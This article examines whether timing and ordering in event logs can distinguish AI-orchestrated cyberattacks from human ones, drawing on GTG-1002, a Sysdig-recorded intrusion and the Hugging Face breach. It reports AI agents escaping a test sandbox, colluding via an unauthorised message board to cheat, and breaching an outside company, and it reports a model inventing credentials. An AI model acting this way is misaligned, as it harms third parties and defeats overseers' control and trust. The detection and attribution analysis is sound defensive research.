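# Can process mining tell AI-orchestrated cyberattacks from human-driven ones?

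## What is an AI-orchestrated campaign, and what record does it leave?

An AI-orchestrated campaign is a cyberattack in which an AI agent (a language model that acts in a loop) chooses and carries out most of the steps, while people intervene at only a few points. In a human-driven campaign, a person decides each main step, with or without help from AI or scripts. Process mining methods reconstruct how a process runs from time-stamped records. Researchers developed them to study business procedures such as invoice handling, and some have since applied them to security logs.

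The idea of using process mining to tell the two kinds of campaign apart gained a practical motive in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied accounts that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had banned for malicious use of its model Claude. The number of attack techniques an account used was a weak guide to its risk, and the highest-risk case stood out by how an AI agent chained ordinary techniques together. A count of techniques omits their order and timing, which process mining can analyze if a record contains them.

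### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how it becomes an agent. The model makes a tool call, which is text in a prescribed format that names an action, such as running a shell command, and its arguments. A separate program, called the harness, executes the action, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again to get the next tool call. People now mostly use "agent" for systems in which the model itself picks the actions and their order. A system is a workflow if a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls in advance.

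*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that "harness" has no single agreed definition. In most accounts, the model does the reasoning and the harness supplies the tools and constraints. For reading logs, where each part runs matters more than the exact boundary between them. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, while the harness runs on another machine, often the user's own.

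A harmless example shows the record that the loop leaves. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small open-source agent that Valente built and gave ten maintenance tasks in a toy shop application. One task was to fix an off-by-one error in the pages of the product catalogue. The harness first copies the project to a temporary folder and sends the model its standing instructions and the task. The model replies with a brief thought, the name of one tool and an input for that tool. The first call typically lists the files. The harness runs the tool, stores the call and its output, and sends a new request that includes the four most recent steps, because the model keeps no memory between requests. The model then calls a tool to read a file and, after receiving the faulty code, submits a patch. The harness checks the patch, prompts the user to approve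 it, applies it and runs the tests.

The catalogue fix took six tool calls and 18 seconds. The three bug-fixing tasks each took six to eight calls and about 15 to 64 seconds, and the slowest run failed. Six of the ten runs listed files, read a file, submitted the patch, applied it and ran the tests, in that order. Valente ran each task once with one model, so these figures illustrate the loop but don't establish what is typical for agents in general.

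Ark saves every request to the model and every reply, including malformed ones, in a plain text file. The file also records attempts to repair malformed replies and the user's approval or rejection of each patch. A programmer who fixed a bug by hand would leave a changed file and perhaps a shell history, but no written request before each step.

### Four kinds of operator

Four arrangements can produce similar-looking attack activity. They differ in who picks the next step and who carries it out.

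- **A person typing** does both, reading each result before entering the next command.
- **A fixed script** carries out choices that its programmer made beforehand. Vulnerability scanners and scripted exploits belong here.
- **A person directing an AI step by step** keeps the main decisions. The AI may explain an error message, write a piece of code or run a single command on request.
- **An agent running most steps itself** receives a goal and works out the route, and a person perhaps approves a few turning points.

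A script and an agent differ in how they respond to an unexpected result. A scanner works through its predefined patterns, while an agent, as *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes it, can judge which parts of an application look promising, write an exploit on the spot, run it and interpret the outcome. *CAI Fluency* (2025) calls scripted behavior automation and adaptive behavior autonomy, and defines six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars, from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 2, a language model assists while a human executes. At Level 3, the system can complete whole attack sequences, but only in narrow, well-defined scenarios. AI-orchestrated campaigns are closest to Level 4, where the system is meant to handle the whole attack with minimal human intervention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one developer's account of an intrusion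 in which AI automated 80 to 90 percent of the effort and people acted only at critical decision points.

Other classifications have no category for someone who directs an AI one step at a time. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots (decoy systems that attract and record attackers), sorts attackers into prescripted bots, autonomous language-model agents and skilled humans.

Campaigns that mix human and AI work may be the normal case. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control, three of them about behavioural signs. One of the three, a cybersecurity practitioner, said he had always carried out offensive actions through machines, even before language models became common, so he could not separate a human acting alone from a human using AI. He suspected that blended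 use would be the default. Another described a person who assigns a broad task to an agent, which then completes it by methods that nobody requested or authorised.

Three interviews are thin evidence about how attackers behave, but they aren't needed to show that one intrusion can combine scripts, AI agents and manual work. An intruder could run a scripted scan, hand the results to an agent and take over manually when the agent gets stuck. "AI-orchestrated" therefore describes a stretch of activity more accurately than it describes an attacker, and a whole campaign is AI-orchestrated only when such stretches make up most of it.

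### A vocabulary for attack steps

To compare attacks, analysts need common names for the steps. They usually take these from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker methods started in 2013 by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its two main layers are tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as extracting stored passwords from an operating system's memory, and many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of the catalogue that covers company networks. Guru and colleagues used an earlier version with 14 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, the extra tactic came from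 splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

An actor's technique count is the number of different techniques an analyst attributes to that actor. Raw commands rarely come with ATT&CK labels, so the analyst has to map them to techniques, a task that *SoK* describes as inherently difficult and subjective.

### Event logs, cases and traces

Process mining starts from an event log, a table in which each row stands for one action. A row needs at least three entries. The case identifies the run to which the action belongs, the activity is the action's name, and the timestamp gives its time. A simplified log of a bug fix, with invented times, could look like this:

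| Case | Activity | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| run-01 | list files | 10:00:00 |
| run-01 | read file | 10:00:03 |
| run-01 | apply patch | 10:00:12 |
| run-01 | run tests | 10:00:14 |

A trace is the time-ordered sequence of events in one case. Here it is ⟨list files, read file, apply patch, run tests⟩, and the inter-step times, the gaps between consecutive events, are 3, 9 and 2 seconds. Engineers who build agents use the word "trace" more broadly. Gunsilius and colleagues, for example, use it to mean the full record of messages, tool calls and results in a run. A process-mining trace keeps only the names, order and times of events, unless the analyst adds their contents back as extra columns.

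The analyst has to make a choice for each of the three columns, starting with what counts as a case. If one account opens five sessions in a day, treating each session as a case gives five short traces, while treating the account as the case gives one long trace that may mix unrelated jobs. The attacked system may have neither identifier, in which case the analyst has to use something like a network address or a login.

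How much an activity name reveals depends on the agent's tools. Ark has separate tools for listing and reading files, so its tool names already describe much of what it does. An agent whose only tool is a command line would produce a trace with the same name repeated hundreds of times. The analyst would have to look inside each call and name it by what it did, perhaps using the program it launched or an ATT&CK technique.

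The gap between two timestamps can cover more than one activity. In the example, the 9 seconds before the patch include the time the model took to write it and the time the user took to approve it, and the table doesn't show how long each took.

### Who holds which log

Because the model and harness are separate, the same attack leaves two very different records. The company serving the model keeps a provider-side log. The model has no memory, so the harness must send it whatever it needs to choose the next step. The provider therefore receives the prompts, the tool calls and those results that the harness passes back. The attacked system keeps a target-side log, which typically includes executed commands, newly created processes, logon sessions, file access and network traffic, according to MITRE's October update.

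| | Provider-side log | Target-side log |
|---|---|---|
| Contains | Prompts, model replies, tool calls, results returned to the model | Commands, processes, logons, file access, network traffic |
| Lacks | Actions the harness took without involving the model; effects on the target that no tool reported back | The prompts, the reasons for a step, and any direct sign of who or what chose it |
| Readable by | The provider | The attacked organisation, its security contractors, or whoever runs the honeypot |

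A third record, the harness's own log, would often be the most complete, but in an attack it sits on a machine the attacker controls, so investigators only sometimes recover it.

Research on agent logs has mostly studied records that developers keep of their own agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 core studies, published between 2024 and August 2026, on how these logs are produced, structured and analysed. Logging systems commonly record the inputs and results of each operation, runtime data such as timestamps, token use and cost, and enough context to link several operations to one run. Fewer record the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Most collect this information from inside the agent's software. A smaller group intercepts traffic at the boundary, such as at a gateway between the agent and its tools or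 at the operating system's kernel. Boundary collection catches activity that logging inside the agent misses, but it usually captures less context, so someone has to work out which agent and task an event belongs to. This problem is worse for logs collected on the target's side, because the defender has no access to the agent's software.

The provider's record also has gaps. If an attacker spreads a campaign across several accounts or providers, no single company can piece it together. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on private hardware leaves no provider-side log.

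Access to the records is the other difficulty. Anthropic's staff could examine 832 banned accounts because the company holds the records, but outsiders have only the published, anonymised results. Check Point Research, part of a security company, reports that only Anthropic's monitoring of its own service detected GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The disclosure did not include indicators of compromise, the addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could look for in their own systems, so independent researchers disputed it. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it shared.

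Many more people have target-side logs, but these logs seldom record whether an attack involved AI, which a researcher would need to know. The practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that security teams responding to intrusions do not track this because it does not help them stop the attack. The people who can best tell that an agent was involved usually cannot see the victim's system.

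### Malicious, automated, or decided by an AI?

Discussions of AI attacks often conflate whether the activity is malicious, whether it is automated, and whether an AI is making the decisions. Almost any combination of answers is possible. Ark's bug fix is automated and an AI chose the steps, but it isn't malicious. A criminal's password-guessing script is malicious and automated, but no AI makes the decisions. When an intruder reads a chatbot's suggestions and types them in by hand, the target sees human typing, although an AI picked most of the moves. A company that hires testers to attack its own network with an agent may see the same commands in the same order as in a real AI-orchestrated campaign, the only difference being that the testers have permission.

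Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Malice depends on purpose and authorisation, which a sequence of commands does not contain, though a prompt in a provider-side log may reveal them. Speed and regularity help show whether the activity is automated. To tell whether an AI is making the decisions, an analyst has to examine how each step depends on the previous result, though a well-written script with many branches can imitate some of that dependence.

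Knowing whether an AI made the decisions in an attack can help a provider choose which of many suspicious accounts to investigate first. Guru and colleagues found that autonomous orchestration set their highest-risk case apart. The distinction matters less to a team with an intruder in its network. A software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said of agents and humans, "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them," and recommended that defenders treat agents exactly as they treat human attackers, which is sound advice for such a team. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments, because a method that separates bots from people in honeypot logs detects automation but might still group a fixed script with an AI agent.

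## Why do technique counts fail to pick out orchestrated campaigns?

Techniques are easy to count because analysts already list them when they describe an attack in ATT&CK terms. A long list also used to suggest an experienced, well-funded attacker. Guru and colleagues found that this no longer holds among people who misuse an AI model, and most of the case against technique counts is based on their study.

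### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

The study covers accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarized each account's activity in writing, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

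Each account also received a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is the sum of three components.

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, threat-intelligence signals, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is; programming interfaces and agentic coding tools score highest |
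| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

Claude itself grades the technical sophistication, using the account's prompts and tool calls.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition for ARiES so that incomplete cases would stay visible. Suppose the user of an account builds working malware but has no known victim, and the case scores 30, 30 and 0 (invented figures). Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 60. The drawback is that ARiES measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

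### The weak link between breadth and risk

Across the 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated with the risk score at r = 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring 0.27 gives about 0.07, so technique count accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variation in scores.

The espionage actor GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while the median account used 16 techniques. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar counts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The number of techniques also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

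Unusual techniques would be no better as a warning sign, because they were rare. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches analyzed an earlier version of the same data, covering 11 months. According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions in that data involved uncommon techniques, and some attackers used as many as 40 or 50 techniques.

Which techniques an account uses still matters. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network) had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk nearly as well. Several other techniques that attackers use inside a compromised network, such as extracting stored credentials, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk actors than in the whole group.

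The plain count does badly partly because it gives every technique the same weight, although lateral movement made up only 0.7 percent of observations and the most common techniques barely separated high-risk from low-risk accounts. About 84 percent of accounts used Claude for defense evasion, and the highest- and lowest-risk actors did so about equally often. Giving more weight to the techniques that better separate high-risk from low-risk accounts would probably improve the ranking.

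That advantage may shrink as more accounts use AI inside compromised networks. Between the first and second halves of the study year, observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid user accounts, rose 8.9 percent, while phishing fell 8.6 percent. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 percent, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around the model to be a more durable sign of high risk.

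### How much the study can support

ARiES measures risk, and the published data have no label for autonomy, or how many of the steps an agent chose by itself. The correlation of 0.27 therefore doesn't measure how well a technique count would predict orchestration. The choice of interface is a poor substitute for a label for autonomy, because about 80 percent of the actors used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a person can direct one step at a time or leave to run.

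Some of the findings may also result partly from how the score is built. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells (hidden control pages on a hacked server) "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring." If those weights feed into an account's total, part of the ten-point gap for lateral movement follows from the formula. Guru and colleagues tested for one kind of circularity by removing technical sophistication from the score. The ranking of all 832 accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. That check doesn't show how much the technique weights contribute.

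The technique counts come from written summaries, which could bias the correlation in either direction. Accounts that investigators examined closely probably have longer summaries, which yield more techniques and may also yield higher impact scores, and this would inflate the correlation. Techniques that the summaries omit would lower it. Random sampling error is a smaller concern, because with 832 accounts the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.27 is about 0.21 to 0.33.

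The claim about orchestration depends heavily on GTG-1002. That case used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, so a count would at least place it in the upper part of the group. But any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag dozens of other accounts. This is a good argument against relying on a count, even for a reader who distrusts ARiES. It is weaker as evidence about orchestration, because some of those other accounts may also have let an agent run most of the attack. GTG-1002's score of 100 doesn't independently confirm that the case was exceptional, because Anthropic had investigated and publicized the campaign months before it published the scoring method.

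Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) concludes that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of actor the company investigated. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or orchestrated the work directly. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show how common such operations are, but they do make it less likely that GTG-1002 was a one-off.

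### Twenty attacks by the same AI model

An experiment can avoid the missing label by having an agent run every attack. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulated networks. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and usually state-backed group that runs long campaigns against chosen targets. One attacker model, Claude Opus 4.6, took on five identities in turn: the Russian groups APT28, APT29 and APT44, the Chinese group APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each identity was a set of standing instructions built from that group's page in ATT&CK.

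The agent attacked a company network of about 20 machines and a military network of about 15. The 20 runs covered every combination of five identities, two networks and two AI defender models. The defender had a 30-minute head start in each run. The attacker broke into the company network in all ten runs. In the military network, which had stronger internal barriers, the ten runs ended in successful defenses or stalemates.

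An agent ran every attack, but the technique counts ranged from 16 to 41 in the company network and from 3 to 24 in the military one. With the APT44 identity and the same defender model, the agent used 30 techniques in the company network and 3 in the military network. An agent stuck at the edge of a network can do little but scan and guess passwords, so its count stays low however autonomous it is.

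These runs are more direct evidence about technique counts than Anthropic's correlation is. GTG-1002's 30 techniques and the median account's 16 both fall within the range that a single agent produced in these runs, where the count mostly reflected how far the attack got.

Balassone and colleagues were mainly interested in attribution, the job of working out which group is behind an attack. They measured precision, the share of techniques in an attack that also appear in the documented profile of the group the agent was imitating:

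precision = observed techniques found in the group's profile ÷ all observed techniques

In the company network, precision was 80 percent for APT29 (33 of 41 techniques), 71 percent for APT28, 64 percent for APT41, 60 percent for APT44 and 55 percent for Lazarus. Balassone and colleagues argue that an analyst could plausibly mistake such attacks for those of the real groups, and that someone without special skills could use an agent to frame another country.

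Balassone and colleagues also report that the agents used only 4 to 34 percent of the documented techniques that were possible in these networks, and they write that the results "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles." An agent can still have high precision if it uses a small part of a group's repertoire and little else. High precision may also be easy to reach because many groups share common techniques. An attack in the style of APT29 might match APT28's profile nearly as well, and only a comparison with the other four profiles would show whether the imitation was specific. The experiment does show that a list of documented techniques is easy to copy in part, which weakens it as proof of identity, but it didn't test whether analysts would name the wrong group.

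Balassone and colleagues also did not test whether AI attacks differ from human ones, because no human team attacked the same networks. They report that every run opened with the same scanning and password-guessing techniques. In eight of the ten company-network runs, the agent also took over the same piece of the defender's own software, which none of the group profiles would have predicted. Such habits might help recognize an agent, but people with the same tools and starting point might behave the same way. The habits could also be specific to this one model or to the harness that all the main experiments used. A preliminary trial with another harness reproduced the distinctive techniques of two of the five groups.

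The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed the harness and one of the two defender models, and serves that model to customers. The firm that provided the simulated networks also has an author on the paper. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. A finding that AI agents can pass for state hackers helps a company that sells AI-based defense, so replication by a group with no product to sell would be valuable.

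### What a table of techniques leaves out

A technique count first turns a trace from a sequence into a set of techniques, which removes order, repetition and time, and then replaces the set with its size. Two invented accounts show the effect, with letters standing for techniques.

| | Account X | Account Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | ⟨A, B, C⟩ | ⟨A, B, A, B, A, C⟩ |
| Duration | Three days | Four minutes |
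| Set of techniques | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |
| Technique count | 3 | 3 |

Account Y went back to A twice after trying B and worked far faster than account X, but neither the set of techniques nor the count shows this. The amount of lost information grows quickly with the number of techniques, since 30 techniques can occur in about 2.7 × 10³² orders even if each is used only once.

Anthropic's data probably consist of a set of techniques for each account, with about one entry per technique, however often the account used it. The 13,873 observations average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. Such a set omits the order and timing of the techniques, which would still have been in Anthropic's provider-side logs.

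MITRE's own list of techniques for GTG-1002 also loses the order of the attack. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques alphabetically, so exfiltration, the removal of stolen data, appears directly above the entry for breaking in. The list also contains no lateral-movement technique, although MITRE's written summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement. Lateral movement is the best single marker of risk in Anthropic's data, and GTG-1002 is Anthropic's highest-risk case. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques for the same campaign, and two forms of lateral movement were among those they singled out.

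The mismatch may arise partly because MITRE works from public reports while Anthropic has its own records. An actor's technique count can also change with the version of the catalogue, even if the actor's behaviour doesn't. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* uses version 19, which contains techniques that version 18 lacked. One of these, Generate Content, is among the 26 in MITRE's list.

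Sequence methods are an obvious thing to try because they use the order and timing that these lists omit, but it is unclear whether that information separates agents from people. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's risk to an agent that executed steps and made tactical decisions with little human input. They describe this in prose for one campaign and do not compare the order or pace of its steps with those of other accounts. A skilled person and an agent might also follow a similar route because some steps depend on others, such as stealing a password before logging in with it.

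### MITRE's catalogue since June

In their June study, Guru and colleagues called for new ATT&CK categories to cover behavior that links several techniques, such as an agent running a whole attack or choosing its own targets. They said they were already discussing this with MITRE. According to the security company SCYTHE, the April edition of ATT&CK had added several AI-related entries, including the GTG-1002 campaign and techniques such as Generate Content and Query Public AI Services.

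The October edition went further, but its release notes mention no entry for autonomous orchestration. MITRE announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a new campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions, which are ways of slipping a language model instructions that its operator did not intend. These entries describe attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that an AI system carries out.

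Analysts can currently record that an attacker obtained an AI tool, as MITRE does for GTG-1002, but MITRE's technique list doesn't capture that Claude worked with minimal human involvement. That detail appears only in the written description. A dedicated entry for AI-run attacks would make them easier to find and count, but the list would still be unordered. Analysts would also need other evidence that an agent was in charge before adding the label.

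MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes Attack Flow, now in version 4, a separate format for showing how the steps of an attack connect. It helps defenders turn the evidence from an incident into "connected flows". Unlike a list of techniques, a flow can show that one action led to another, or that two actions both led to a third. Without clock times, the links give an order of events but not their pace. The center's *2025 Impact Report* includes more analysis of such flows in its plans for 2026.

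Software records an event log as the actions happen, but an analyst reconstructs an Attack Flow from whatever evidence survived, so its links partly reflect the analyst's judgment. An outsider drawing GTG-1002 as a flow would have to rely on what Anthropic and others have published about which step led to which.

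## What do public accounts say about the order, pace and human role in these campaigns?

Outsiders learn about these attacks from a few written accounts, usually by the company that detected the attack. The accounts include durations, peak rates and estimates of how much of the work humans did, but rarely the event log behind these figures.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days tracing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The account is based on Anthropic's provider-side logs, which record only how the group used Claude.

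Anthropic divides the attack into six phases. In the first, people chose a target. The AI then surveyed the target's systems, found and tested weaknesses, collected credentials and used them to get further into the systems, extracted and sorted data, and wrote up the results. It worked on several targets at once and could resume a campaign across sessions over several days.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People approved the move from surveying to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's web summary, published under the same title, gives the number of these interventions as "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign."

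In one of two worked examples that include times, the AI found and exploited a weakness over one to four hours, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In the other, the AI extracted a database over two to six hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operator therefore accounted for roughly 1 to 14 percent of the combined time. This range is hard to compare with the 80 to 90 percent figure because Anthropic doesn't define the unit of work behind that figure.

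Anthropic derived the estimate from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" and writes that the tempo proves the use of an autonomous model. Further evidence was that the model took in much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Because speed helped establish that GTG-1002 was AI-orchestrated, the case can't serve as an independent test of whether speed reveals orchestration.

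The web summary first gave the request rate as "thousands of requests per second." Within a day, on November 14, 2025, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second," a rate about a thousand times lower. The corrected wording could describe a short burst, since 5,000 requests at three per second would take less than half an hour.

Even the corrected figure doesn't give the time between steps within a session, because several copies of Claude worked in parallel. For example, 20 sessions that each made one request every ten seconds would together produce two per second. No one typing by hand could match that combined rate, but an ordinary script could.

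The order of the phases is also an ambiguous sign of AI control. According to Anthropic, Claude broke attacks into smaller tasks for sub-agents, while the software around it tracked their state and managed the transitions between phases. People built that software, so a process model reconstructed from the log might partly describe their design rather than choices the AI made during the attack.

### The dispute over GTG-1002's autonomy

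Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a larger human role in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. A person also reviewed the findings from the first survey of a target before Claude started testing for weaknesses. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people and called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic."

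These remarks fit the published estimate if the 80 to 90 percent covers only tactical work during an attack, not building the framework. People also had reason to keep checking Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that did not work.

Klein added that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop presents this as circumstantial evidence of who the attackers were. It also matters for timing analysis, because activity that ran at a machine's pace from second to second still followed a human schedule over days.

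Critics objected mainly that the report lacked evidence others could check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized it for omitting indicators of compromise and said it described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticizes the missing indicators. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt," and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get more out of AI models than anyone else.

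Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organizations it has information-sharing agreements with. Those indicators would help the organizations look for the same attacker, but they would do little to settle the argument about autonomy, because an IP address or a file fingerprint doesn't show whether a person or the AI chose each step.

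Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still did not know how the chains of agents operated, how often people intervened or how reliable the output was. She asked for evidence on these points. Timestamped prompts and tool calls would provide much of it.

### The intrusion that Sysdig recorded

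*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on May 10, 2026, using target-side logs of commands and cloud requests captured by researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company. Clark, who directs the research team, concludes that an AI agent ran the attack after the initial break-in. *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) reports that AI drove the entire attack.

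Clark's timeline has clock times for the main steps, which the account of GTG-1002 lacks:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the vulnerable system |
| 18:23:45 | First command |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen credential in the cloud account |
| 19:30:30 | First login to an internal server |
| 19:32:23 | Last of eight sessions on that server, copying database contents |

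Clark puts the full attack at under an hour, but these times span about 69 minutes. The timeline shows no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credential. The attacker was connected or sending requests for only about 21 minutes. The pause might mean that a person stepped in to pass results from one program to another, or that an automated job waited its turn. It isn't possible to tell which from the victim's side of the record.

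The final stage was much faster, with eight sessions in 113 seconds. Clark describes its pace both as one block of commands every ten seconds and as "sub-second." Neither description exactly fits the timeline, in which the sessions start about 16 seconds apart on average. Five of the blocks Clark reproduces have start times, and the gaps between them range from 8 to 22 seconds. An agent that reads a result and writes the next commands could plausibly take that long, as could a person pasting prepared text.

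Clark bases the case on what the commands contained rather than on their speed, and grants that sophisticated scripts are also fast and parallel. The attacker guessed at the contents of a database that nothing on the server had identified, and left a note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do." The commands seemed to be formatted so that a program could read their output, and later steps reused values that earlier ones had uncovered.

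An event log would omit most of this evidence unless it had extra columns for the commands' contents. It would still show that a search came before the use of what it found, but Clark accepts that a script with enough parsing logic could produce the same pattern. Clark argues that neither a script nor a person at a keyboard explains all four signs together. A person who pasted in commands written by an AI is harder to rule out, because the AI could then have produced the formatting and the note while the person still decided each main step.

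Defining a case would also be hard here. The eight sessions came from six network addresses but used the same login key, so grouping events by address would split one short burst of activity into several traces.

Clark released the timeline, selected commands and some network addresses, but not the full recording. The post doesn't say whether the compromised system was a honeypot, and no model provider is known to have confirmed that an agent was involved. Sysdig sells intrusion detection tools, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

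### The Hugging Face breach

The largest published count of steps comes from an incident in which nobody had ordered an attack. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system." The company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion during internal cybersecurity tests.

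According to OpenAI's technical report, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of material that would help them solve their test problems. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and the test setup left out the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. The breach was therefore not a misuse campaign, but it is still valuable evidence because Hugging Face identified an agent from its own records and OpenAI then confirmed it. The disclosure does not explain how Hugging Face ruled out a conventional script.

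A companion replay to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) covers 17,613 logged actions from July 9 to 13, grouped into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The daily totals appear in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment, setting up remote control |
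| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Movement into computing clusters and the network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code systems |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Removal of data, keeping access, cleanup |

The busiest day averaged one action every 11 seconds, and July 10 averaged one every 76 seconds. The pace of an agent-run intrusion can therefore look modest when averaged over a whole day, even if the actions came in bursts.

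Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized shared message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If those 700 produced all the logged actions, they averaged about 25 each over the five days. This average is rough because the agent and action counts come from different records.

The message board also complicates the order of events. OpenAI describes agents posting credentials and findings that agents in other test runs then used. If an analyst treats each agent as a case, an agent's trace will leave out the message from another agent that explains what it did next. Treating the whole incident as one case keeps both the message and its use, but mixes them with the work of hundreds of other agents.

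People set the tests but did not direct the intrusion, though they had chances to stop the activity that led up to it. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to scanning inside the research network. They traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service and shut it down. The tests resumed on July 7, and OpenAI did not detect the activity connected with the Hugging Face breach until July 19.

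Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face had other AI agents reconstruct the timeline from the log and separate real damage from decoy activity, which the company estimates took hours instead of days. An analyst who mined the raw log without separating out the decoy activity would include it in the model of the attack.

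Outside investigators also saw some of the evidence. Staff from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. No comparable outside review of GTG-1002 or the Sysdig intrusion is known.

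### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes several more campaigns, again as seen by the provider. The level of autonomy varied between campaigns and sometimes within a single group.

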